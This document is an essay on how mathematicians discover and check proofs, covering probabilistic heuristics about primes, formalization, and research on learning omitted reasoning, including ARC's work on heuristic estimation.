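Some mathematicians have left detailed records of their work without a researcher observing them. In July 2011, Tao started the third Mini-Polymath project by posting a problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad on a blog and inviting anyone to help solve it. The problem concerns a finite set of points, no three of them on the same line. A line rotates about one point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. The task is to show that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. Participants found a proof in 74 minutes.

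Alison Pease and Ursula Martin classified the comments and found that about a third dealt with examples, a fifth with conjectures, and only about one in seven with the proof itself. A conventional write-up would have kept little besides the comments on the proof. Martin and Pease also studied a sample of discussions on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians ask one another questions. About 90% of the questions received a full or partial answer, and in 37% of the discussions someone acknowledged an error.

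These records show that mathematicians will make mistakes in public and correct them there, at least in an informal setting. They also contain people's reasons for rejecting each other's ideas, which a single person's notes would lack. However, people choose what to post and may test an idea privately first. Organisers chose the Mini-Polymath problem because strong school students could solve it in an afternoon. People who answer questions on MathOverflow are often passing on something they already know, so a quick answer there may not involve any search.

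### Reading and checking proofs

A reader has to supply whatever a proof leaves out, so studies of reading give some idea of how much that is. Keith Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians decide whether short arguments were valid proofs. They sometimes wrote out a rigorous proof of a doubtful step, but they also reasoned informally or tried examples. For example, someone who reads that a square number never leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4 might try 4, 9, 16 and 25 before looking for the reason.

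Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) compared the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates reading short proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, while the students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as the formulas. Inglis and Alcock took the back-and-forth movements as a sign that the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why one line followed from the previous one. This is an inference, because eye movements only show where a person looked.

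Experts sometimes disagree about a proof even after filling in its gaps. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, describe a later study in which 109 mathematicians judged an undergraduate-level calculus proof. Of the group, 27% called it valid, and the 73% who called it invalid gave three different reasons. Hanna and Larvor suggest that the minority may have treated the text as a recipe from which they could make a valid argument themselves. If so, the two groups disagreed about how much a proof may leave to its reader.

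Research papers are much longer than the proofs in these experiments. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) examines how referees check them, using interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, as well as 100 technical reports. Interviewees said that checking a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent weeks on one. They looked for the place where the difficulty had to be, and seldom read line by line. One said, "Even if the paper is 70 pages, I open to page 37." He knew where to look because he had thought about the problem before.

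That skill depends on knowing about failed attempts. An expert who remembers where earlier approaches failed can go straight to the point where a new approach needs a new idea, but the paper may not mention the earlier ones. Referees also grow suspicious when a result seems too strong for the methods behind it, or when the level of detail suddenly changes.

Referees rarely found a mistake that invalidated a result. More often, they could not see how the author got from one line to the next. Authors could usually fill these gaps, but sometimes the referee remained unconvinced without finding an error. One editor asked several people for opinions on a paper and received no replies. He learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but none of them had found the mistake. Training on journals would not have exposed a model to their doubts.

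These accounts are mostly recollections, and the interviews concentrated on higher-ranking journals. Greiffenhagen did not watch referees at work. He had no access to any journal's archive, so he obtained reports from interviewees who were willing to share them. Smaller surveys support the main finding. In one, only half of 13 editors expected referees to check every detail.

Gaps in published proofs have different origins. *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* (Frans and Kosolosky, 2014) sets out a classification by the philosopher Don Fallis. An author leaves an "enthymematic" gap by working out some steps and then omitting them from the text. In an "untraversed" gap, the author never checked the steps in detail. Fallis thinks that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with gaps that nobody has checked in detail, although he admits that it is hard to find an undeniable case. A fuller record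 of the author's work would supply the steps missing from an enthymematic gap, but a person or model that wanted the steps missing from an untraversed gap would have to do new mathematics.

Referees have also taken some reassurance from an author's reputation and from the assumption that whoever wrote a paper had worked through it. AI weakens that assumption. Hadari and Koberda report that in September 2026 a journal asked one of them for an opinion on a paper that he came to suspect was entirely machine-written. He could not tell how much AI had helped, because the author had disclosed its use only vaguely.

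### What happens when someone fills every gap

A formal proof has to fill every gap, so its length gives a rough measure of what the informal proof left out. The de Bruijn factor is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first languages for computer-checkable proofs. In 2000 the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured the factor for several texts and found values of around four. He compressed the files first so that long names and repeated phrases would not distort the comparison.

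The factor measures almost nothing but routine detail. It also depends on the tools and on who writes the proof. A formal proof can cite a lemma from a library as a paper cites a book, so the same theorem needs fewer lines once the library has grown. Much of the length of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis may come from the way a machine wrote it.

Formalization can still reveal more than routine detail. In December 2020 Scholze asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid" vector spaces, a new setting for mathematical analysis. He thought it might be his most important theorem, but the proof was so intricate that he still had some doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin took on the project, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The team had checked the hardest part in Lean by June 2021 and finished the whole proof in July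 2022, confirming that the theorem was correct.

In his account of the first six months, Scholze wrote that he had not previously understood why his own argument worked. At one point the proof switches from the real numbers to a more complicated number system built from whole numbers, and he had not known why this was necessary. To formalize an auxiliary result, the team had to develop some theory of convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. This led Scholze to see that his proof turned a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the whole numbers.

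Pólya knew the reason for his choice in his proof of Carleman's inequality and left it out. Scholze had a valid proof before he had the reason, so even a perfect recording of him finding the proof would not have included the explanation. Training data that stopped once the proof was found would miss cases like this. However, this is one person's account of an exceptionally difficult proof, and nobody has counted how often formalization teaches authors something about their own work. The people who formalized the proof were also mathematicians who discussed the argument with Scholze as they worked. A program that produced the same Lean code overnight might not have led him to the reason.

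### Thinking without words

Many mathematicians say that they do not think in words. In a 2016 study, Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene looked for signs of this in the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 specialists in the humanities and social sciences (Dehaene 2017). They scanned the participants' brains as they made quick, intuitive judgements about whether statements were true. According to the study's entry in the online archive NeuroVault (*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*), mathematical statements activated the same set of regions in the mathematicians whether they concerned algebra, analysis, topology or geometry. The other group did not show this pattern. These regions lay outside the areas usually associated with understanding the meaning of language, and those language areas responded more to the non-mathematical statements.

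The mathematicians needed language to take in the statements, which were given in words, but the scans suggest that they then evaluated them by other means. They may still have been able to describe their thinking, as people can give directions for a route they worked out by picturing the streets. The study also tested snap judgements, which are very different from a search for a proof. Comparing experts with non-experts also cannot show how the ability develops. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari suggests teaching advanced mathematics to beginners and watching for changes.

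The main evidence about the content of such thoughts is what mathematicians say about them. In 2010 Thurston started a MathOverflow discussion, "Thinking and Explaining", by asking how people's private thinking about mathematics differed from the way they explained it to others. Tao replied that he often treats inequalities as questions about money. To prove that X is at most Y, he asks whether someone who can afford Y can also afford X, and he thinks of weights as changing the prices. For Carleman's inequality, the question is whether e times the original sum is enough to pay for all the geometric means.

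Tao also described lying on the floor and rolling around with his eyes closed to understand a gauge transformation, which changes how a system is described without changing the system. He was trying to work out how waves of different frequencies affected one another, and the transformation later won him a prize. Tao uses various physical analogies and wrote that "none of these analogies show up in my published papers", although he had tried to convey some of them in a textbook.

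Another contributor, François Dorais, admitted to hiding a mental model from his students. To explain a complicated construction on infinite branching trees, he drew five vertical lines and told the class that they were trees seen from the side. He was actually thinking of the case where each tree is a single branch, which made the drawing exact and the result trivial. Vivek Shende said that he tries many things that have essentially no chance of working, which exposes him to examples. Weeks or months later he has a feeling about what to do, but he cannot observe what happens in between.

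Even an accurate report may be of little use to someone else. Early in his time as Thurston's student, Benson Farb told him which problem he planned to study. Thurston stared into the distance for two minutes, then said it was like a froth of bubbles with a bounded amount of interaction between them. Farb wrote this down but had no idea what it meant. After three years of work, he had solved the problem and thought Thurston's phrase summed up his thesis. He had written down the right mental model at the start, but he couldn't use it until he had done the mathematics.

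Tao's experience is more encouraging. He finds he can communicate at this intuitive level with close collaborators, who already know roughly how he pictures the problem. If models are like Farb, a collection of mental images will help them only if they also get a great deal of practice.

### Whether famous mathematicians are typical

Much of what is commonly said about mathematical thought comes from quotations by a few well-known people. Hanna and Larvor object to generalizing from these quotations, because experts can misunderstand how they work and disagree with one another. They cite a study in which 112 mathematicians rated how well each of twenty adjectives described one short proof. The proof came from a book of proofs chosen for their beauty, yet most participants rated it below the midpoint for aesthetic qualities. In a follow-up, pure mathematicians who knew where the proof came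 from rated it more highly than those who did not.

Hanna and Larvor's main example is Thurston's essay on proof and progress, which had more than 900 citations across its editions. Thurston wrote it in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that some mathematicians, including him, were announcing theorems before publishing full proofs. Readers often treat the essay as a neutral description of how mathematicians work, but Thurston had a reason to stress how much understanding passes through conversation, because he was defending his decision to explain his ideas in person before writing everything down. Hanna and Larvor also point out that he warned against assuming that everyone shares one practice of proof. They argue that his defence strictly applies only to pioneering work, where nobody else yet knows enough to referee the proof.

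The MathOverflow discussion calls for similar caution, because people chose whether to contribute, and those with a vivid image to describe had more reason to do so than those who simply calculate. Still, Tao's account is enough to show that at least one important result owed something to a method that its published proof omits, though not how many other results do.

### The front and the back of mathematics

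In 1991 the mathematician Reuben Hersh divided mathematics into a "front" and a "back", like a restaurant's dining room and kitchen, a distinction he borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The front is papers, textbooks and lectures, where everything is precise and in order. The back is mathematicians talking in their offices, where the work is "fragmentary, informal, intuitive, tentative". He argued that keeping the public out of the back helps preserve a myth that mathematics is certain and proceeds by pure logic.

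For *Does Mathematics Look Certain in the Front, but Fallible in the Back?*, Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2011) recorded three graduate lecture courses in mathematical logic (the front) and attended weekly meetings between a supervisor and his doctoral students for almost a year (the back). The lectures were less polished than Hersh's account suggests. One lecturer wrote a bare formal proof on the board, but as he wrote he told the students that one step was a useful trick and that an odd-looking formula would make sense in a minute. Lecturers also mentioned that some proofs were hard to find and that published work contained errors.

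The meetings were tentative, as Hersh said, but their standards were no looser. In one, a first-year student sketched a proof on the board. The supervisor could not find a mistake, but he doubted the proof because the same argument seemed to prove a much stronger result, one that did not depend on the size of the set involved, and he did not believe that result. They could not settle the matter, and he told the student to write the argument out in detail. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock conclude that the back contains the same kind of reasoning as the front, at an earlier stage. They also deny that papers mislead anyone by leaving out the search, and compare a paper to a film, which nobody expects to be a documentary about how it was made.

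This is a good reply to Hersh's charge that the front creates a myth, but it does not solve the problem for training data. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock themselves say that the history of discovery is "almost entirely absent" from lectures and papers. Even if that omission is honest, it can deprive a learner of something useful.

Their observations partly support both sides of the argument about records. The supervisor and student built their new argument largely from techniques in published proofs, which suggests that a model could also learn a lot about research from finished work. But the lecturer's remarks about tricks and the supervisor's reason for doubting the sketch were spoken, so they would appear in a transcript but might never appear in a paper. The supervisor's doubt is also an example of what Tao calls a sense of smell, and the supervisor could put it into words. The study covers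 only one supervisor and one branch of mathematics, so it cannot show how often mathematicians can do this.

### Which omissions the studies document

The evidence is strongest that written proofs omit routine steps. Referees complain about these omissions in their reports, and the de Bruijn factor roughly measures them. Researchers have also directly observed failed attempts, in think-aloud studies and public collaborations, but these were short attempts at problems that somebody had already solved. For failures that last months, such as when Tao's team overlooked the thirteenth term, the only evidence is the accounts of the people involved.

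Reasons for choices are partly documented, many of them in the lecture recordings and supervision meetings. This suggests that people can often state their reasons and usually do so aloud. Scholze's experience suggests that an author may find a proof first and the reason later, but the only evidence for this is his own testimony.

Almost everything known about mathematicians' mental models comes from their own reports. Brain scans and films of blackboard work are consistent with the claim that mathematicians think in pictures and movements, but they cannot show which picture someone had in mind or whether it helped. Someone who saw Tao rolling on the floor, for example, would have needed his own account to know what he was thinking.

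How mathematicians judge what is worth proving has had the least direct study, because most experiments begin by giving them a problem. In the supervision meetings, though, the supervisor and his first-year student spent much of their early time looking for a problem that the student could realistically solve. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock add in *Sources for myths about mathematics* that the researchers they watched chose between seeking a proof and seeking a counterexample by estimating which was more likely to succeed and how long it would take. An observer can record such decisions and some of the reasons for them, but it may take years to become clear whether they were good, and none of these studies followed anyone for long enough to find out.

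## How false heuristics produce true mathematics

Researchers deciding whether to look for a proof or a counterexample need some idea of which they are more likely to find. For statements about prime numbers, they often get it by pretending that the primes are random. They know this is false, because chance plays no part in whether a number is prime. The blog post *goldbach a curious conjecture* (2019) describes the method as "interesting nonsense". The method has nevertheless predicted a good deal of true mathematics, and number theorists have worked out in unusual detail where it goes wrong.

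### Cramér's model

In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér proposed treating each whole number n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others, where ln n is the natural logarithm of n. He took this probability from the prime number theorem, by which roughly one in every ln n numbers near n is prime, or about one in 4.6 near a hundred and one in 13.8 near a million. The model therefore has the right overall density of primes, but the assumption of independence makes it false.

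Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498. The model also predicts how accurate such estimates will be for larger numbers. If the primes up to x were random, their count would almost certainly stay within about √x of the estimate, much as the number of heads in a long run of coin tosses stays close to half. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, note that a precise version of this statement, applied to the real primes, is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A false model gave the right estimate for the number of primes ninety years before anyone proved it. A grader who penalized every false step would reject the model's assumption that the primes are random, along with the impossible case that suggested the weights for Carleman's inequality.

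Other predictions are badly wrong. The model gives n and n + 1 a probability of about 1/(ln n)² of both being prime. Summing this over n predicts about 6,247 pairs of consecutive primes below a million, and the total grows without bound. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

### Repairing the count of twin primes

Twin primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many such pairs. Cramér's model treats n and n + 2 just as it treats n and n + 1, so it again predicts about 6,247 pairs below a million. The true count is 8,169. Random variation in the model would typically move the count by only about 80, so it cannot explain the difference.

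The model has overlooked how divisibility links the two numbers. If they were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so both are odd half the time, and the estimate should double. For divisibility by 3, the correction goes the other way. Two independent numbers both avoid multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but n and n + 2 both avoid them only when n leaves a remainder of 2, which happens a third of the time. The estimate therefore needs a factor of 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4. The same calculation gives 15/16 for the prime 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying the factors for all the primes gives

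2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this correction in 1923, before Cramér proposed his model, as part of a conjecture about every fixed pattern of primes. The correction raises the prediction to about 8,248, which is 79, or 1%, too high. For consecutive numbers, the factor for the prime 2 is zero, so the absurd prediction disappears.

| Below one million | Cramér's model | With the correction | True count |
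|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 78,627 | 78,627 | 78,498 |
| Pairs n, n + 1 | 6,247 | 0 | 1 |
| Pairs n, n + 2 | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |

Hardy and Littlewood did not regard such reasoning as proof. Banks and colleagues quote their comment that probability "is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics". Hardy and Littlewood knew of a similar argument whose answer depends on an arbitrary choice. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. Treating these divisibility tests as independent gives a probability of about 1.12/ln n, which is 12% too high. One could just as reasonably test every prime below n, which would halve the probability. Pólya later suggested testing primes up to about n^0.56, which does give 1/ln n, but only someone who already knew the answer would choose that cutoff.

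### Maier's theorem

Mathematicians knew about these flaws, but for decades they generally trusted the model on questions where small divisors seemed likely to average out, such as how many primes lie in a fairly short interval. Near 10^100, for example, an interval of length (ln x)³ contains about 12 million numbers. The model predicts about 53,000 primes there, give or take a few hundred, and the percentage error should shrink towards zero as x grows.

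Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the discrepancy does not always shrink as the numbers grow. For any fixed power of ln x greater than the first, there are intervals of that length, arbitrarily far out, that contain more primes than predicted by some fixed percentage, and others that contain fewer by some fixed percentage.

Small divisors are again responsible. Of the ten numbers after any multiple of 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), only the first is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Of the ten after that, four are not divisible by any of these primes, namely those 11, 13, 17 and 19 above the multiple. Cramér's model gives the two blocks almost the same expected number of primes. With 210 alone, the effect averages out over a long interval. Maier used the product of many more primes, increasing their number as x grew, so the effect persisted.

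The result was a great surprise, although a later proof needs only tools available in the mid-1930s. Newer models reproduce Maier's irregularities, even though they are still false because the primes are not random. Andrew Granville's version first discards every number with a small prime factor, then chooses at random from the rest with a higher probability to compensate. Banks and colleagues instead remove a randomly chosen remainder class for each prime, such as all the numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

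The models also disagree about the largest gaps between neighbouring primes. In Cramér's model, the largest gap up to x is close to (ln x)², while in Granville's it is at least 1.12 times that. Among the primes up to 10^18, the largest gap relative to (ln x)² is 1,132, which is 0.92 times (ln x)², so the computed gaps do not yet show which model is right.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned Cramér's prediction about the overall count into a theorem. Atle Selberg had already shown that the hypothesis implies that almost all intervals somewhat longer than (ln x)² contain about as many primes as Cramér's model predicts, so Maier's intervals are now known to be rare exceptions.

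MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof also covers a related family of functions. This generalization rules out what number theorists call exceptional zeros. In 2019, Banks and colleagues still had to allow for such zeros, and showed that if they existed, gaps in their model would sometimes exceed any fixed multiple of (ln x)². The proof removes that possibility, but it does not settle how large the largest gaps between primes actually are. Spektrum's *KI-Modell findet die größten Lücken zwischen Primzahlen* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol considerably improved the known estimate in August, which is progress on Cramér's question but does not answer it.

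The twin prime conjecture and the Hardy–Littlewood formula for counting twin primes both remain unproven. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and by 2014 other mathematicians had reduced the distance to 246. Julia Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) lowered it to 240 without AI. Days later, OpenAI announced a bound of 186, which Weijie Su had obtained with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Su said in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that refining the numbers further will not bring the bound down to 2. The methods behind these bounds have trouble distinguishing numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number, and Su regards this as a structural obstacle. The heuristic predicts the number of twin primes to within 1%, but it provides no way around this obstacle.

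### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Shared intuition can also do damage when people treat it as proof. From the late nineteenth century, a group of mathematicians led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. Their classification of surfaces was a major achievement of its time. But they often assumed without proof that the figure they were studying behaved like a typical one, and the group's standards loosened over time.

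In 1946, for instance, Severi claimed that a surface defined by an equation of degree six could have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. Nobody could settle the question by looking at a few familiar examples, but in 1996 Wolf Barth disproved the claim by constructing such a surface with 65.

Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, set out the Italian school's proofs in a book in 1935 and became dissatisfied with them. He and André Weil then helped rebuild the subject on modern algebra, and Kunihiko Kodaira later reworked the classification of surfaces. Much of what the Italians believed turned out to be true. Jaffe and Quinn, whose complaint prompted Thurston's essay, still cited the school as a warning about what happens when mathematicians speculate beyond what they can prove.

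Cramér's model does less harm largely because its users know that it is false. They state its predictions as conjectures, and anyone with a table of primes can check many of them. The Italians published intuitions as theorems, and readers had no similar way to check them. Someone who learned the subject from their papers would have picked up a powerful way of thinking but not which conclusions to doubt.

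### The presumption of independence

Number theorists decide informally when to trust an argument like Cramér's. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether exact rules could make that decision. They start from the step that all these arguments add to ordinary deduction. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how the events are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen, and we revise the estimate if we later find a connection.

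They contrast a proof verifier, such as Lean, with a heuristic estimator. The verifier gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof. The estimator takes a statement and a set of arguments, and always returns a probability, even if the set is empty. It takes a set because a new argument can overturn an old one, whereas one valid proof settles the question for good.

Revising a heuristic can reverse its conclusion. Ekedahl's *Prime number heuristics* discusses primes of the form 2^m + 1. Cramér's rule makes each of these numbers prime with a probability roughly proportional to 1/m. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the rule predicts infinitely many such primes. But 2^m + 1 is composite whenever m has an odd divisor greater than 1, so it can be prime only when m is a power of two. Adding 1/m over the powers of two gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is finite,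 so the revised prediction is finitely many. Mathematicians know of five: 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537.

Christiano and colleagues give a smaller example that can be checked completely. A circuit takes three random bits, each 0 or 1, and its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating every gate as independent gives each of those two gates a 3/8 probability of being 1, so the estimate for the output is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input, so they tend to have the same value, and the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. An argument that includes the shared input should move a good estimator towards the right answer.

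They list properties that such an estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up consistently and should not change because of an irrelevant argument. They knew of no estimator with all of these properties. They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that is impossible. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we guess 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the correct proof has moved the guess further from the true value. Someone could deliberately make the estimate worse by choosing which true facts to present.

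The informal method applies to many conjectures. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures, and that Cramér's model supports about 30%. They warn that their bias may have affected these figures. Conjectures that were later proved are better evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem by entirely different means.

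### The Alignment Research Center's programme

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Running the system on random inputs is of little use if the catastrophe is rare. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10^−18. Someone who understands this structure can estimate that probability from about three million samples, whereas seeing all three events occur together would take about 10^18. But if the events were wrongly assumed to be independent and in fact always happened together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

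In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that, given a short explanation of a network's structure, some estimator can predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in a similar running time. The estimator must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, it means that the estimate can't rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

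The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains this with the numbers up to 2^30, just over a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If one checks a thousand numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, a surplus of 40, sampling gives an average of 40/1,000. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the thousand scores don't change its estimate for the rest, and it gives 40/2^30. When ARC published the example in June 2026, part of its justification depended on the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of that hypothesis now guarantees that the scores nearly cancel over long ranges, although it does not show that individual scores are independent.

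The main practical result so far from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concerns neural networks with random, untrained parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that tracks the approximate distribution of values from layer to layer without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer in practice because nobody had optimized the code. It does not yet handle trained networks, where training has created the kind of connections that a presumption of independence misses. ARC hopes to record these connections as they form during training. In its June overview, ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind, and says that "continued failure will be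 a huge red flag".

ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better than sampling, by a modest but growing margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases where this holds and a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The original, weaker principle, that the estimator can match sampling, is still a conjecture.

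### Where the knowledge of limits is kept

A learner who knew only that primes behave as if they were random would expect thousands of pairs of consecutive integers below a million in which both numbers are prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3. To use the idea well, the learner also has to know that small divisors make it fail, how to correct for them, and which questions remain doubtful after the correction.

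Much of this is in print and could be used as training data. Banks and colleagues describe the model's "well-documented weaknesses" in a research paper, and Maier could publish his discovery because it was a theorem. Teaching material covers the limits too. Ekedahl's slides have a section on pitfalls, and Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, introduces the model together with three results that contradict it. Christiano and colleagues quote a 2012 blog post in which Tao gives the general rule, which is to allow for the correlations you can see and then treat what is left as independent.

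Some of the knowledge is harder to find. Banks and colleagues note that most of the numerical evidence for precise forms of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture appears only on web pages, not in books or journals. They also mention a "folklore" belief about how many numbers must remain when one removes a remainder class for each small prime, and they list finding even a heuristic reason for it as an open problem. Specialists evidently share an expectation that none of them has justified in writing. Asking them about it might reveal their reasons, or might only confirm that they share the expectation.

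The decision to apply a model at all is also largely informal. Christiano and colleagues observe that experts trust Cramér's model for "global" questions without an exact definition of "global". If people could prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as otherwise random, they could reach any conclusion by choosing the properties carefully. Somebody therefore has to judge which properties matter, and the published corrections give examples of that judgement but no procedure for making it.

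Before 1985, experts did not know that the model failed in short intervals, so recording more of their conversations would not have revealed the failure. A learner with a computer could have found the twin-prime error without help by counting pairs up to a million. Maier's discrepancy is much harder to see in a table, and finding it took a mathematician who doubted the model enough to look for a proof that it was wrong.

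## Whether models can learn the missing reasoning

The twin-prime count shows that a learner can recover some omitted knowledge from results alone. How much it can recover depends on how hard the missing steps are to find. Computer scientists study this with a small puzzle called parity learning, whose difficulty they can calculate.

### Learning from answers alone

In one learning problem, each example is a row of 30 random bits, each 0 or 1, with an answer that depends on the same ten positions every time. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those ten bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Programmers call this the exclusive-or of the ten bits. The learner isn't told which positions count and has to work them out from many examples. There are 30,045,015 possible choices.

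Each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 35 examples will almost always leave only the right one. But finding it is hard. A learner with nine positions right and one wrong predicts the answer correctly half the time, which is no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't show that the guess was close.

Suppose each example also shows the working: the first chosen bit, then the exclusive-or of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. The learner can compare the first partial result with each of the 30 columns and keep the column that always matches. It then looks for the column that turns the first partial result into the second. With at most 30 candidates at each of ten steps, the search takes no more than 300 tests, instead of up to 30 million.

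Developers train neural networks by repeatedly making small changes to the parameters that reduce the average error, using the gradient to calculate the direction of each change. In parity learning, the gradient is almost the same whichever positions are secret, so slight inaccuracies in calculating it hide the difference. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that the number of updates a network needs to learn parity grows exponentially with the length of the row if it trains on answers alone, but only polynomially if it also trains on the partial results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves similar results for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network used in current language models. When training supplies the correct partial results, this simplified transformer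 can learn the rule in a single update.

Kim and Suzuki also point out that the negative result applies only to learners that receive nothing but averaged and slightly inaccurate gradients. Each example amounts to an equation in 30 unknowns, one for whether each position counts. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations by combining them, finds the secret positions from a few more than 30 examples if every answer is correct. Parity therefore shows that the usual way of training a network can miss a rule that another method finds easily, not that omitted steps are impossible to recover. Missing steps are also often easier to recover in real mathematics than in parity, because a failed attempt can reveal what went wrong, as the infinite bound did for Carleman's inequality.

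A model may need to write out intermediate steps only during training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn parity from intermediate steps and then, stage by stage, learn to give the answer without writing them. The transformer in the proof needs only four layers for 16 secret bits. If this result carries over to mathematics, a model could learn from records of discovery and still write short proofs. But the theorem covers only parity. According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), it is still a conjecture that a much broader class of problems requires a chain of thought for efficient learning.

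### Reconstructing the thoughts behind a text

Few authors supply their working, so some researchers ask a model to write it for them. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a published text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They call a passage X and the latent thoughts behind it Z, and train a model on the two together. In symbols, the model learns

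p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

where p(Z) is the probability of the thought and p(X | Z) is the probability of the passage given that thought. Pólya's weights, for example, become easier to predict after the thought that AM–GM needs nearly equal terms and that the final sum should be simple.

The model also has to learn to infer thoughts from text. In the training data, each thought has an equal chance of coming before or after its passage. When the thought comes first, the model practises using it to predict the passage; otherwise, it practises inferring the thought from the passage. Markers distinguish the two cases.

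Ruan and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematical reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, write thoughts that filled in background knowledge and missing steps for 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They then trained copies of TinyLlama for a further 8 billion tokens on different versions of the material and tested them on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems.

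| Material for further training | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% |
| Fresh text from the same collection, no repeats | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| Original text with latent thoughts | 25.4% |

The copy trained on latent thoughts beat one trained on almost 17 times as much original text. Part of this gain must have come from the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, which had learned a lot of mathematics elsewhere and could pass some of it on. Its paraphrases with added reasoning account for about 14 of the 20 points between the top and bottom of the table.

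The remaining six points are harder to attribute to the teacher. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the paraphrases and the thoughts, in similar quantities, so the training data differed mainly in how it linked reasoning to text. The score fell to 22.4% when Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, and to 20.3% when they trained the model as before but made it reason in ordinary text during the test.

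They also ran experiments in which the teacher did much less. GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts for only 240 million tokens, enough for TinyLlama to learn how to write its own. TinyLlama then worked through another 1.9 billion tokens in a loop:

1. For each passage, the model writes four candidate thoughts.
2. A program gives each candidate the weight p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), where q(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes this thought after seeing the passage.
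3. The program picks one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights.
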